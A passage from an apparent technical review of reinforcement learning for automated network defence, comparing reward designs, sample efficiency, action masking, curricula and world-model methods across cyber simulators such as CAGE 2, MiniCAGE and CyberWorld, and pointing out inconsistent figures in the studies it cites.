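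The experiments used PPO to train 25 policies for each combination of reward, network size, turn order and set of actions, or 3,750 policies in total. Training ranged from 0.5 million steps on the smallest network to 2.5 million on the largest. Each policy was then tested on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The averages below are for the version with decoys, across all network sizes and turn orders.

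| Reward | Compromised nodes | Worst 5% of episodes | DT (thousandths) | DR′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 | 2.45 | 0.31 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | 2.33 | 0.12 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The gap between the two rewards for a clean network and the two dense rewards is large, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. For every reward, the worst 5% of episodes are only slightly worse than the mean. The sparse positive and dense negative rewards have the same DR′ in the paper's table, so the table does not support the text's claim that dispersion across runs is two orders of magnitude higher for dense rewards.

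Averaging over sizes gives the large networks most of the weight, because 50 nodes offer far more to lose than two.

| Nodes in the network | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.87 | 9.75 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 6.58 |
| Dense negative | 0.98 | 1.28 | 3.21 | 8.19 | 17.78 |
| Sparse negative | 1.19 | 3.59 | 7.47 | 12.43 | 26.76 |

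The choice of reward hardly matters with two nodes but matters a great deal by 20. This table omits the complex dense reward because one of its published figures, an average of 8.73 nodes held by the attacker in a five-node network, must be wrong. The overall mean of 6.21 implies that the correct figure is about 1.65, and the same error seems to have inflated the averages reported for this reward under each turn order.

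The clearest result comes from the experiments with 50 nodes and the attacker moving first. The best (lowest) possible score there is 0.90, because the attacker gets in on 90% of steps whatever the defender does. All 25 sparse positive policies and all 25 sparse positive-negative policies reached that score. None of the dense policies did, and the dense negative ones averaged 12.53.

The difference is striking, but the task is easy. A policy can reach 0.90 by restoring the entry node on every step without observing the network, and the sparse positive policies did restore a node every time. Because the comparison tests whether training finds one constant action, it is hard to know how well the result applies to a network with many entry points.

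Policies performed worse when turn order was random, whichever reward they were trained with. Averaged over network sizes, the attacker held 4.50 nodes against sparse positive-negative policies, 6.91 against sparse positive ones and 11.75 against dense negative ones. On 50-node networks, the figures were 18.04, 26.98 and 32.39. Sparse positive-negative policies still did best of the three, but they lost more than a third of the 50-node network on average, which is not adequate protection.

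The alternation itself explains only a little of this. Take a defender without decoys that restores one compromised node at every turn. On steps where it moves first, it begins the attacker's turn with a clean network, and the attacker holds 0.9 nodes on average afterwards. On the next step the attacker moves first and adds another 0.9, for 1.8. The average over both kinds of step is

$$\frac{0.9 + 1.8}{2} = 1.35,$$

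which agrees with the best policies without decoys on ten nodes, at 1.34. On 50 nodes with decoys, the best sparse positive and sparse positive-negative runs got down to 0.94, while no dense run did better than about 27. Good policies therefore exist under this order, and training with PPO usually fails to find them. Every policy was tested under the order it trained on, so none of these figures shows how well a policy copes when the order changes later.

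Under random order, DQN did much better with the sparse rewards, averaging 1.23 with sparse positive-negative and 1.42 with sparse positive, against 9.30 with dense negative. Bates and colleagues write that one of the two rewards for a clean network was best with DQN in every setting, as with PPO. In their table, however, dense negative did best when the defender moved first, at 0.77 against 1.25 and 2.12.

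### Why rewarding a clean network works

Every episode in Yawning Titan starts with a clean network. When the attacker moves first, it takes the entry node, and if the defender happens to restore that node right away, it receives +1. The network is then clean again, so the defender can earn the same reward on the next step. The policy receives this reward early in training and more often as it improves.

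Clearing a network that already has several compromised nodes takes much longer. Suppose the attacker holds $k$ nodes and the defender restores one on every step. The attacker compromises another node on nine steps out of ten, so the number it holds falls only on the steps when it does nothing, and clearing the network takes about $10k$ steps. A defender that has lost ten nodes would need a whole episode to recover them. If episodes began with the attacker already holding many nodes, an untrained policy might hardly ever receive the reward.

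The same difficulty appears with clean starts if the defender moves first and has no decoys. The step ends clean only when the attacker does nothing, so even a perfect defender collects about 10 points out of 100. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) tested this case in an earlier, smaller comparison of three rewards and two turn orders, with no random order. The sparse positive reward did better on networks of two and five nodes, but the dense reward did better from ten nodes upwards. On ten nodes, the attacker held 1.76 nodes with the dense reward and 3.91 with the sparse positive reward; on fifty, it held 8.30 and 12.68. When the defender had decoys, which let it block an attack in advance, the sparse positive reward did better again.

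Many averages in the 2025 paper match those in the 2026 paper to the second decimal, so the two evidently share training runs and the earlier paper is not independent support for the later one. The 2026 paper adds a result for the sparse positive-negative reward, which seems to have avoided the problem in this difficult 50-node case. An appendix gives its average as 14.31, but the study's other averages are consistent only with about 1.43, so that figure probably has a misplaced decimal point. A penalty for total defeat may help most in early training, when the policy seldom sees a clean network.

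The penalty for total defeat is a poor training signal on its own. As the defender improves, total defeat becomes rare, and without it the reward is zero on every step, whatever else the policy does. With 50 nodes, this happens very early in training. A defender that restores a compromised node on only half its steps loses a net $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ nodes per step, or about 40 by the end of the episode, so it never receives the penalty and the reward gives it no signal to improve. The attacker holds about 20 nodes on average over such an episode, not far from the 22.84 that sparse negative policies conceded when the attacker moved first.

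### Is sparsity the cause?

Bates and colleagues argue that dense rewards bias policies towards worse solutions. This cannot be the main reason the dense negative reward leads to worse policies in Yawning Titan, because it subtracts one point per compromised node, which is nearly the same as the ground truth score. When the attacker moves first, restoring the entry node every time earns the most under this reward and also gets the best ground truth score, but PPO still fails to find this policy.

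The rewards that did badly all consist of penalties, so the researchers tested whether the negative sign was the cause. On ten nodes, they subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, giving 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise. Scores (lower is better) stayed close to the original's and improved in one case, from 3.91 to 2.61, with the defender first and no decoys. They also made the dense reward positive by giving +1 per uncompromised node, but this was not enough to match the sparse positive reward. With the attacker first and no decoys, the positive dense reward's policies averaged 1.49, compared with 1.57 for the dense negative reward and 0.90 for the sparse positive reward.

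The size of the returns is a more plausible explanation. The standard PPO software trains the policy together with an estimate of future reward, and caps the combined size of their updates. If the estimate needs a large change, its update uses up most of the cap and the policy learns little. When the researchers shifted the sparse positive reward by a range of constants, performance at first changed significantly, even though such a shift should not affect which policy is best. They traced this to the shared cap, gave the policy and the estimate separate caps, and did some retuning. The constant then made little difference under fixed turn orders, although averages under random order with decoys still ranged from 2.02 to 4.98.

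The sparse positive reward has an advantage unrelated to its goal, because it gives a permanently compromised network a value of exactly 0, which is about where the estimate starts. With 1 subtracted from every reward, the same network has a value of $-1/(1-\gamma)$, or −12.5 at the discount factor of 0.92 that the researchers used for this calculation. By the same formula, a lost network of 50 nodes has a value of −625 under the dense negative reward. Dividing the dense reward by the number of nodes would remove this disadvantage and leave the best policy unchanged. The study's checks on sign and constants do not include this rescaling, so some of the apparent benefit of sparse rewards may come from their smaller scale.

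The 2023 experiments on CAGE 2 give mixed evidence about reward scale. Dividing all penalties by ten seriously hurt performance against one attacker, as described earlier. Multiplying them by ten sped up early learning against B-line and barely changed the final scores against either attacker. Large penalties are evidently not always a problem, at least with that PPO implementation.

Bates and colleagues also added a curiosity bonus, which rewards the defender for reaching situations whose outcome it predicts badly. Average returns over 100 steps fell from −16.0 to −18.1 against B-line and from −17.0 to −19.0 against Meander. They suspect the baseline had already learned everything it could. None of the 2023 experiments removed the standard penalties or counted compromised machines directly, so they could not have detected the effect reported in 2026.

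### The claim of lower risk

According to the abstract of the 2026 study, suitable sparse rewards give more reliable training and lower-risk policies. The results are less favourable in MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the study's two simulators. The policies in the table below learned with PPO against the B-line attacker. The last five rows are counts per 100-step episode, and an escalation means the attacker gained root access.

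| | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard CAGE 2 | Sparse negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosts, mean | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 | 2.77 |
| Compromised hosts, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 | 3.64 |
| DR′ | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Disruptions of the factory's server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 | 4.93 |
| Escalations on the factory's server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 | 11.55 |
| Escalations on enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 | 2.25 |
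| Escalations on user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 | 1.07 |
| Restores by the defender | 66 | 75 | 86 | 29 |

The sparse positive reward has the best mean, but its lead is small, and its 95% confidence interval (1.24 to 1.34) overlaps slightly with that of the standard reward (1.31 to 1.51). In the worst 5% of episodes, its policies do much worse than the standard ones, with 3.11 compromised hosts against 2.02. DQN shows the same pattern, with 2.97 against 2.32. On these figures, the standard reward is the better choice for limiting damage in the worst episodes. The higher DR′ also supports this choice, though that measure may be of limited value.

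Sparse positive policies also let the attacker disrupt the factory's server about nine times as often as standard policies did, though still only about once every four episodes. Adding a penalty for disruption made disruptions more frequent, and policies trained on that penalty alone had the most. PPO may have had trouble attributing the penalty to the early mistakes that allowed the disruption, because it arrives long after them.

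The sparse positive policies kept the attacker away from the important machines almost all the time. Escalations fell from 21.80 to 1.31 per episode on enterprise hosts and from 8.12 to 0.33 on the factory's server. These policies used fewer restores than the standard ones, although their reward did not penalize restoring. They made 63 of their 66 restores on user hosts, stopping the attacker near its starting point, as most security teams would want.

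Which policy is safer depends on how harmful a disruption is. Compared with the standard reward, training with the sparse positive reward leads to 0.25 more disruptions per episode and about 20.5 fewer escalations on enterprise hosts. On those two counts alone, an owner who thinks one disruption is worse than about 82 such escalations should prefer the standard policies. The owner of a factory that must keep running could reasonably hold this view. Ground truth scoring doesn't settle which policy is safer, because it counts hosts but not disruptions.

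When scored on the standard CAGE 2 reward, the same sparse positive policies also seem to do well in typical episodes and very badly in some. Their median score per step is better (−0.97 against −1.09), but their mean is worse (−1.37 against −0.99). Bates and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty for disrupting the server, and suggest that further tuning might fix it. But 0.28 disruptions per episode at 10 points each account for less than 3 points, while the means differ by 38 points per episode. Either something else is also going wrong in the bad episodes, or the disruption counts and the scores come from different evaluations.

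The researchers qualify their results more than the abstract suggests. They used default settings for both algorithms, apart from two changes to DQN, and they leave open how far the approach would scale to real networks. They recommend a sparse reward only if it matches the goal and the policy can earn it often during training. The sparse positive reward also requires someone to identify when the network is uncompromised. The owner of a real network can at best report that nobody has found an intruder, so a policy that kept learning from such reports would earn the same reward for missing an attacker as for keeping one out.

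## Why training needs so many trials, and how to need fewer

The MiniCAGE policies in those experiments each trained for 2.5 million steps to defend 13 machines. Rare rewards can slow learning, as they did for the policies trained with sparse negative rewards, but policies with dense rewards also need a great many trials.

### Where the demand comes from

An untrained policy acts more or less at random. With the 145 actions of CAGE 2, the chance that two consecutive actions form a given pair, such as analysing one particular host and then restoring it, is one in $145^2 = 21{,}025$. A 100-step episode contains 99 consecutive pairs, so the given pair turns up about once in 212 episodes, usually when it does no good. For a given sequence of three actions, the chance is about one in three million. The difficulty is somewhat less than these figures suggest, because several sequences may work equally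 well and a policy soon stops acting at random. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to start with coarse actions and refine them gradually, since finer actions give the defender more flexibility but can slow its learning.

The consequences of an action also arrive late. In CAGE 2, the attacker must discover hosts, list a host's services, exploit one of them and gain root access before it can disrupt anything, and it repeats much of this in each subnet. A decoy placed at step 10 may prevent a disruption at step 40. By then the defender has taken 30 other actions, and the learning algorithm needs many episodes to learn which actions mattered.

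Luck makes this comparison harder. Kiely and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −11.78 to −11.01 for the ensemble entry's return against B-line, from 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. An interval of that width implies that single episodes varied with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 6.2 points. To distinguish two policies whose true averages differ by $\delta$, one needs roughly

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

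episodes of each, which is about 300 for a difference of one point. PPO runs no such test, but it has to find small improvements in the same noise.

Noise can make a defence task much harder to learn. In *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*, Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024) trained PPO defenders on a simulated ship's control system. In the easy setting, every alert is correct and every action succeeds. In the medium setting, the detector misses 10% of infections on each step, 10% of actions fail, and some alerts are false or late. After 2.5 million training steps in each setting, PPO's average reward per episode was 0.977 in the easy one and 0.104 in the medium one. A hand-written rule fell only from 0.988 to 0.883, so the medium setting was still quite manageable, and most of PPO's loss came from failing to learn how to manage it.

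PPO needs more steps because it can't keep reusing old ones. With the settings that McFadden and colleagues used in MiniCAGE, it collects 2,048 steps, trains on them six times and discards them. It has to discard them because they show how well the old policy's actions turned out, which is a poor guide once the policy has changed. Over 2.5 million steps, one copy of the simulator would supply only about 1,220 batches. DQN reuses old steps, but it still has to act in the environment to learn about anything it has not yet tried.

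### The cost on a real network

Suppose a step on a real network takes 30 seconds, enough to carry out an action and see some of its effects. Two million steps then take

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 30\ \text{s} = 60{,}000{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 694\ \text{days}.$$

This leaves out the time to reset the machines. In *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026), restoring eight virtual machines took 35 to 90 seconds after each episode. At that rate, 20,000 episodes of 100 steps would add between 8 and 21 days. A company cannot reset its working network, so an attack that succeeded during training there would remain a real attack.

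The early trials would also be intolerable for the network's users. Thirteen of CAGE 2's 145 actions restore a host, so a policy that picks actions at random restores one about every 11 steps, or every five and a half minutes.

Running many emulated networks in parallel would shorten training, but they are expensive. An algorithm that needs millions of steps is impractical to train in an environment where each step takes seconds, so designers choose simulators, which are cheaper and faster but usually less detailed. This is how poor sample efficiency leads to the sim-to-real gap. Speed does not always require losing detail, since MiniCAGE gained much of its speed from better code. An algorithm that needed a hundred times fewer steps could train in an environment a hundred times slower in the same total time, which would make emulated networks practical.

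### Policies that had not finished learning

Even 2.5 million training steps may be too few. McFadden and colleagues trained PPO in MiniCAGE with default hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. They then trained three other versions, each with one setting changed: the learning rate (how far each update moves the policy), the discount factor or the clipping range. They ran each of the four versions 20 times, for 2.5 million steps per run.

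The final scores differed greatly. The default version and the one with altered clipping had levelled off by 2.0 to 2.5 million steps. The versions with an altered learning rate or discount factor were still improving when training stopped, and their runs varied more. This result seems to conflict with one of Wilson and colleagues' reasons for choosing PPO, which was that they consider it robust to changes in such settings.

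Some of the difference between versions may come from how fast they learn. A version that was still improving might have caught up with another million steps, so the experiment ranks the settings only for the training budget it used. Intermediate scores can also mislead. At 500,000 steps, a lucky run with the altered learning rate could have made that setting look second-best, although its average was lower. Of the 66 studies that McFadden and colleagues reviewed, 28 gave no evidence that their policies had stopped improving.

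Choosing settings also multiplies the number of training steps needed. The 80 runs used 200 million steps, which would take about 190 years at 30 seconds per step. A designer therefore has to tune the settings in a simulator, and those settings may not suit the real network.

### Masks, curricula and hierarchies

Some trials teach a policy almost nothing, such as an order to clean a machine that is still carrying out the previous order. Action masking removes these choices. In the version that Wilson and colleagues used, the policy's neural network gives each action $a$ a score $\ell_a$. A mask adds $m_a$, which is 0 for a valid action and a huge negative number for an invalid one, before the scores become probabilities:

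$$\pi(a \mid o) = \frac{e^{\ell_a + m_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b + m_b}}.$$

The probability of an invalid action is then practically zero, however high its score.

A curriculum starts with an easier version of the task. Wilson and colleagues trained policies in an easy setting for 850,000 steps, then in a medium setting until step 1.7 million, and then in a hard setting. In the hard setting, the detector misses a quarter of infections on each step and a quarter of actions fail. Performance dropped sharply at each change and then recovered. The table gives average rewards in the hard setting, with four runs for each kind of learned policy.

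| Defender | Average reward per episode |
|---|---|
| PPO | −2.791 |
| Hand-written rule | −1.895 |
| PPO with a mask | −0.743 |
| PPO with a curriculum | −0.569 |
| PPO with both | 0.137 |

These are large gains for little effort. The masked policies reached this performance in under a million steps, but a million steps at 30 seconds each would take almost a year on a real network.

A mask can also build the designer's mistakes into the policy. If it forbids restoring any host without an alert, the policy can never learn to clean up a silent infection, and further training will not reveal the problem. The simulator may compute the mask from facts that a real defender lacks, such as whether an order to contain a machine has succeeded. The policy then trains with hints that will be missing or wrong in use. Hicks and colleagues report a proposal by Molina-Markham and colleagues to derive masks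 from explicit preconditions for each action, which would at least let other people check the masks.

Masking showed less benefit among the competition entries in CAGE 2. Over 100 steps, a PPO entry with a mask averaged about −17.7 against B-line and −24.2 against Meander, while one without a mask averaged −17.2 and −22.9. In 30-step episodes against Meander, the masked entry did better, scoring −6.5 compared with −8.0. Different teams built the two entries, so the mask may not explain either difference.

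A curriculum can teach a policy habits that it later has to unlearn. For example, a policy that spends 850,000 steps in an environment where every alert is true may learn to rely on alerts. A curriculum also needs an environment with adjustable difficulty, which in practice means a simulator.

Hierarchical policies, like the CAGE 2 entries with a selector and a specialist for each attacker, divide the task instead. Kiely and colleagues found that these entries generally did best. One averaged −12.8 against B-line and −17.7 against Meander over 100 steps, clearly better than the single PPO policies above. Another averaged −57.7 against Meander, so a hierarchical structure doesn't guarantee a good score. The competition compared scores, not training steps, and several specialists may need more trials in total than one generalist. The selector is also a new point of failure, because it must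 assign every attacker to one of the specialists, even an attacker absent from its training.

### Demonstrations and logged data

A policy can avoid much of its random exploration by learning from demonstrations. *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2020) tested this on a simulated web-hacking exercise. Agents received 100, 200 or 500 demonstrations and then trained for 100 episodes. An agent without demonstrations needed almost 2,000 episodes to match the agent with 100 demonstrations, and its full 100,000 episodes to match the one with 500.

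Such hacking exercises have a known solution to demonstrate, but incident response has fewer agreed answers. Imitation also fails when the policy reaches situations it was not shown. A policy that departs from the expert's choice on 1% of steps will make at least one such departure in 63% of 100-step episodes, and the expert may never have demonstrated how to recover. The extra 100 episodes of practice may have helped with this in the hacking exercise, but practice again requires an environment where failure does little harm.

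Offline reinforcement learning needs no trials because it trains on records of past decisions and their results. This is attractive because companies already keep logs, but a log shows only what happened after the actions that people took. Suppose that all 145 actions in some situation have a true value of −10, and that the algorithm's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will then be around −4.7, so a policy that picks that action will do much worse than estimated. Ordinary training would correct the estimate by trying the action, but offline training cannot. Cautious offline algorithms therefore lower the estimates for actions that are rare in the log, which keeps the policy close to what the analysts already did.

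Learning from logs is better suited to intrusion detection than to network defence. If analysts have labelled traffic as an attack, the algorithm can work out the reward for either verdict, including the one that nobody gave. For network defence, the log would have to show what the attacker would have done if the defender had isolated a different server. *Real-time Network Intrusion Detection via Decision Transformers* (2023) applies a method that treats reinforcement learning as sequence prediction to intrusion detection.

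Logs are also open to tampering. *BAFFLE* (2022) concerns backdoors hidden in datasets for offline learning, which are behaviours that stay dormant until a chosen trigger appears. An intruder who could write to a company's logs might plant a backdoor in a defensive policy later trained on them.

*Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) combines emulation with simulation. According to Du and Kiekintveld, Hammar and Stadler measured statistics on an emulated network, trained policies in a simulation based on those statistics, and tested the policies on the emulated network. The policy can train for millions of steps that each take little compute, but its training leaves out anything the statistics fail to capture.

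### Practising on predicted experience

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict what the environment will do next. Two recent papers use world models in the style of Dreamer, a family of algorithms developed for games and robots. Training repeats a short loop:

1. The policy acts in the real environment for an episode or more, and the program stores every step.
2. The world model trains on the stored steps.
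3. Starting from stored situations, the model predicts what would follow if the current policy kept acting.
4. The policy trains on these imagined runs, with no further steps in the environment.

*CyberWorld* (Masukawa, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used this loop in CyberWheel, a cyber gym where the defender tries to catch the attacker by placing and removing decoys. After each real episode of 50 steps, the program updated the model 32 times and the policy 32 times. Each update drew 256 stored steps, and the imagined runs were 15 steps long. If every stored step starts an imagined run, the policy trains on about 120,000 imagined steps for every 50 real ones.

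The model's memory has two parts, a running summary $h_t$ of the past and a guess $z_t$ about the current situation:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, e_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

When the defender has a real observation, encoded as $e_t$, the model uses it to form $z_t$. In imagination there is no observation, so the model uses its prediction $\hat z_t$ instead. Most hosts look the same from one step to the next, so a model can score well by predicting that nothing will happen. Masukawa and colleagues therefore gave details that change five times the weight during training. When training the model to predict rewards, they also gave half the total weight to the few steps with large rewards or penalties.

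The study compared five ways of describing the network to the model. The main two were a list of facts about each host, such as whether it is a decoy or has raised an alert, and the same facts arranged on a graph of connections. The other three were the list combined with the graph, a text description of the network, and the list with text and image prediction added.

### What CyberWorld saves

The main experiment used a network of 15 hosts and a budget of 52,500 steps per run, with three runs for most combinations of method and attacker. It compared each method with a fixed rule that places decoys and then stops. The table shows how many steps each method took before its average return first beat that rule's. Fractions mark the cases where some runs never beat the rule, and the average number of steps then covers only the runs that did. "Graph PPO" is PPO with CyberWorld's graph description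 and budget but no world model.

| Attacker's aim | PPO, up to 3.2 million steps | Graph PPO | CyberWorld, list | CyberWorld, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server downtime | 3,078,400 (1/3) | 25,875 (2/3) | 3,633 | 3,600 |
| Server downtime, following the network's layout | 2,310,400 (2/3) | 4,017 | 4,933 | 5,525 (2/3) |
| Data theft | 2,630,400 (2/3) | 11,367 | 3,900 | 4,600 |
| Data theft, following the network's layout | Never | 9,117 | 31,650 (2/3) | 15,750 |

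Against the first three attackers, CyberWorld needed roughly 400 to 850 times fewer steps than PPO. At five seconds a step, CyberWorld's full training run would take about three days on a single network, and PPO's would take about six months.

The world model is probably not the only reason for this result. Graph PPO has no world model and also beat the rule in 11 of 12 runs, often after a similar number of steps. The measure may make both methods look better than they are, because it counts the first time that the average of ten training episodes exceeds the rule's score, and an erratic policy has many chances to do that by luck. Ordinary PPO instead had to beat the rule with its average on a separate 30-episode test.

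The world model's advantage over graph PPO appears after that first success. Late in training, graph PPO received 66 to 237 penalties per 100 episodes for exceeding the decoy limit, depending on the attacker, while CyberWorld with the graph received 0 to 15. This is a real difference in stability, but an action mask could enforce the decoy limit. Masukawa and colleagues deliberately left every action available at every step and did not test graph PPO with a mask.

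CyberWorld's policies were not very dependable either. Once they had beaten the fixed rule, the list and graph versions beat it again in only 21% to 51% of later episodes. Against the data thief that follows the network's layout, the graph version's final median return was −4, about the same as doing nothing.

The saving also shrinks on larger networks. With 50 hosts and the simpler downtime attacker, PPO succeeded in all three runs after about 457,000 steps, only 15 to 19 times as many as CyberWorld. The paper reports that the number of episodes needed stays roughly constant up to 100 hosts, but this counts only successful runs. At 100 hosts, the list and graph versions each succeeded in 4 of 12 runs, and graph PPO in 7 of 10. The fixed training budget allowed only 157 episodes at that size, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with longer training.

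### When the model is wrong

A policy trained in imagination can exploit the model's mistakes, much as other policies exploit bugs in a simulator. Masukawa and colleagues examined the model's predictions for one episode in which the attacker was the data thief that follows the network's layout. The model received four real observations and then had to continue without any more. It predicted the broad state of the network roughly correctly, but it failed to foresee new alerts, often predicted no reward when the attacker touched a decoy, and mistimed large penalties. The network in such a model is quieter than it should be, so a policy could learn that waiting is safe. This may be why some policies earned about the same return as doing nothing, though the paper does not test the connection.

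Errors accumulate over an imagined run. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.95, it gets 15 steps in a row right only 46% of the time. For an idealised version of their model, Masukawa and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best in imagination falls short of the truly best one by at most

$$\frac{4\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,(\varepsilon_{\text{mech}} + \varepsilon_{\text{strat}}),$$

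where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty, and the two errors measure how far the model's probabilities can be from the truth for the network's mechanics and for the attacker's choices. With CyberWheel's $R_{\max}$ of 5,000 and the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.997, a combined error of just 0.01 allows a shortfall of 22 million points. The best and worst conceivable returns are only about 3.3 million apart, so the bound gives no practical assurance. It describes the worst case, and the actual policies did far better than that.

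The loop has a built-in way to correct errors in the model, because a policy that has learned to exploit one will act on it in the next real episode, and the result goes into the model's training data. On a real network, however, the policy would have to make a real mistake before each such correction.

### Training on an emulated network

Du and Kiekintveld trained FOE-Dreamer on an emulated network instead of a simulator. The network has eight machines running real web, database and login services, with scripted users and attackers. Every five seconds, the defender can isolate or reboot a machine, watch it more closely, set a trap or wait. Eight copies of the network ran in parallel for three days, which allows at most about 390,000 steps in total, given the episode length and the fastest reset time.

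The model keeps three kinds of information apart:

- $z_t$ covers what the defender can influence, and its prediction depends on the defender's last action.
- $u_t$ covers the activity of ordinary users, and its prediction depends only on $u_{t-1}$.
- $\tau_t$ summarises the attacker's behaviour, based on the defender's last ten observations and actions.

The policy takes $z_t$ and $\tau_t$ as input. The split is meant to keep training from crediting or blaming the policy for a burst of alerts that ordinary users caused. Imagined runs last 30 steps.

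The baselines were Rainbow and IQN, both more advanced variants of DQN. The scores below are average returns over 100 steps, with the standard deviation across five training runs for the learned policies. Of the two attackers, Avoidant withdraws from a machine at the first sign of a trap, while Enticed continues if the target looks valuable.

| Defender | Avoidant | Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 ± 7 | −38 ± 5 |
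| Without the separate user part | −62 ± 12 | −48 ± 11 |
| Without the user and attacker parts | −78 ± 16 | −58 ± 14 |
| Rainbow | −102 ± 20 | −76 ± 17 |
| IQN | −118 ± 26 | −84 ± 21 |
| Hand-written rule | −138 | −88 |
| No defence | −178 | −285 |

FOE-Dreamer's losses are about half of Rainbow's, but the comparison is uneven. During training, the part of the model that summarises the attacker learns to predict the attacker's next action and target, using correct answers from the emulated network. Rainbow and IQN are not given this information. The fairest comparison is probably between Rainbow and the version of FOE-Dreamer without both extra parts, which scored −78 against Rainbow's −102 in one case and −58 against −76 in the other. Its losses were about a quarter smaller, but with only five runs each, the difference could be due to chance. The finished policy does not need the correct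 answers, but training this way on a live network would require them, and real intruders do not reveal their next target.

Modelling users separately from the defender can also introduce errors. The model predicts user activity independently of the defender's actions, but isolating a machine cuts off the people working on it. Du and Kiekintveld acknowledge that containment violates this independence assumption. The model may therefore predict that people keep working on a machine the defender has just isolated, and a policy trained on those predictions could misjudge how much isolation disrupts their work.

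Some of the trained policies' failures affected users. Against Avoidant, the policy sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting a machine before it had identified the attacker. Against Enticed, it sometimes used both of its traps within 30 steps, leaving none for when the attacker moved to another machine. Du and Kiekintveld have not yet counted how often either happens.

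## What simulators leave out

Even on FOE-Dreamer's emulated network, the defender could act only once every five seconds and had only five kinds of action. A more realistic network would not remove limits like these. Hicks and colleagues therefore divide the sim-to-real gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its hosts, users and attackers. The modelling gap is the difference between the network, simulated or real, and the decision problem the policy solves. It covers what the policy observes, which actions it has, how its steps relate to real time, and what the reward measures.

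Training on a working network with real users and attackers would eliminate the virtualisation gap but leave the modelling gap unchanged. The distinction between the two gaps comes from discussions among practitioners, who did not measure how much each contributes. It still helps locate faults, though a change that narrows one gap can widen the other.

CAGE 2, for example, has no action for patching a host (updating its vulnerable software) or disconnecting it, though human defenders routinely do both. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) added these actions. It gives each host a patch score, which is the probability that an attack on it fails. A patch raises the score by 0.3, and every attack lowers it by 0.35, so a single failed attack undoes more than one patch. This is unrealistic, because an update on a real network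 stays in place however often someone attacks the machine. PPO learned about equally well with and without the new actions, but that result doesn't show whether the patches behave like real ones.

Running the same actions on an emulated copy of the network would expose such errors. The designers of CybORG, the software that CAGE 2 runs on, planned to support this. But the public release contains only the simulator, and the developers have confirmed that work on the emulator has stopped, according to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*.

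### From a log entry to a number

When an intruder on a Windows machine runs a program that reads the memory where Windows keeps login credentials, a monitoring tool can log this as a few lines of text. An analyst could read these lines directly, but a policy needs them converted to numbers. *NetForge RL* (Jankowski, 2026) describes a simulator that generates artificial log entries of this kind and converts them in four stages, each of which can lose information.

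1. **Recording.** An action in NetForge produces a log entry only when it finishes, so the defender cannot see an attack in progress. On a real network, the machine may not have the monitoring tool at all.
2. **Delivery.** The entry travels to a central store, with a delay that depends on the difficulty setting. By the time it arrives, the intruder may have moved on.
3. **Encoding.** A program counts short sequences of characters in the entry, gives rare ones more weight, and compresses the result to 128 numbers. This works for any log format, but it ignores the entry's division into fields, such as the program that acted and the program it acted on.
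4. **Averaging.** The defender of each zone of the network receives the mean of the eight latest entries there, $\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} e_i$, where $e_i$ is the encoded form of entry $i$.

Averaging the entries may be the biggest problem. The alert is only one of eight entries in the mean, and the mean doesn't depend on their order, so a failed login before the alert looks the same as one after it. If ordinary users in the zone generate two entries per step, the alert drops out of the mean after four steps. The policy also receives other features of its zone, which may partly compensate.

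CAGE 2 leaves out the log and would reduce the same alert to two bits that mean "exploit", with no record of which exploit it was or where it came from. Tholl and colleagues shorten this further by giving each host one number for activity (0 for none, 0.3 for a scan, 1 for an exploit) and another for the attacker's access (0 for none, 0.3 for unknown, 0.6 for ordinary user, 1 for full control). The access scale places "unknown" halfway between none and ordinary user, although it is not a level of access. A neural network can learn to treat it differently, but this takes more training.

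Simulators can also give policies information that no real monitoring tool could reliably supply. The workshop participants complained of such "magic" observations, including a flag for each compromised host. NetForge's fast version comes close to this, because it computes one alert value per host directly from the host's true condition. It runs about 250,000 steps per second across 4,096 copies on an ordinary laptop processor, while a single copy of the detailed version runs 144. At those rates, two million steps would take eight seconds instead of almost four hours. But a policy trained in one version cannot be used in the other, because their observations differ in shape and meaning. A short training run in the fast version raised the defenders' average reward from 0.13 to 0.71, but Jankowski cautions that this does not show a policy could master the detailed version.

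### Situations that look the same

Once an observation has lost information, two situations that need different actions can look identical. In MiniCAGE, 5% of exploits do not appear in the defender's next observation, as McFadden and colleagues describe. Suppose that the attacker always scans a host before exploiting it, and follows 90% of scans with an exploit on the next step. A host that the attacker scanned one step ago now shows no activity. Either the attacker left it alone or the exploit went unreported, and the probability of a hidden break-in is

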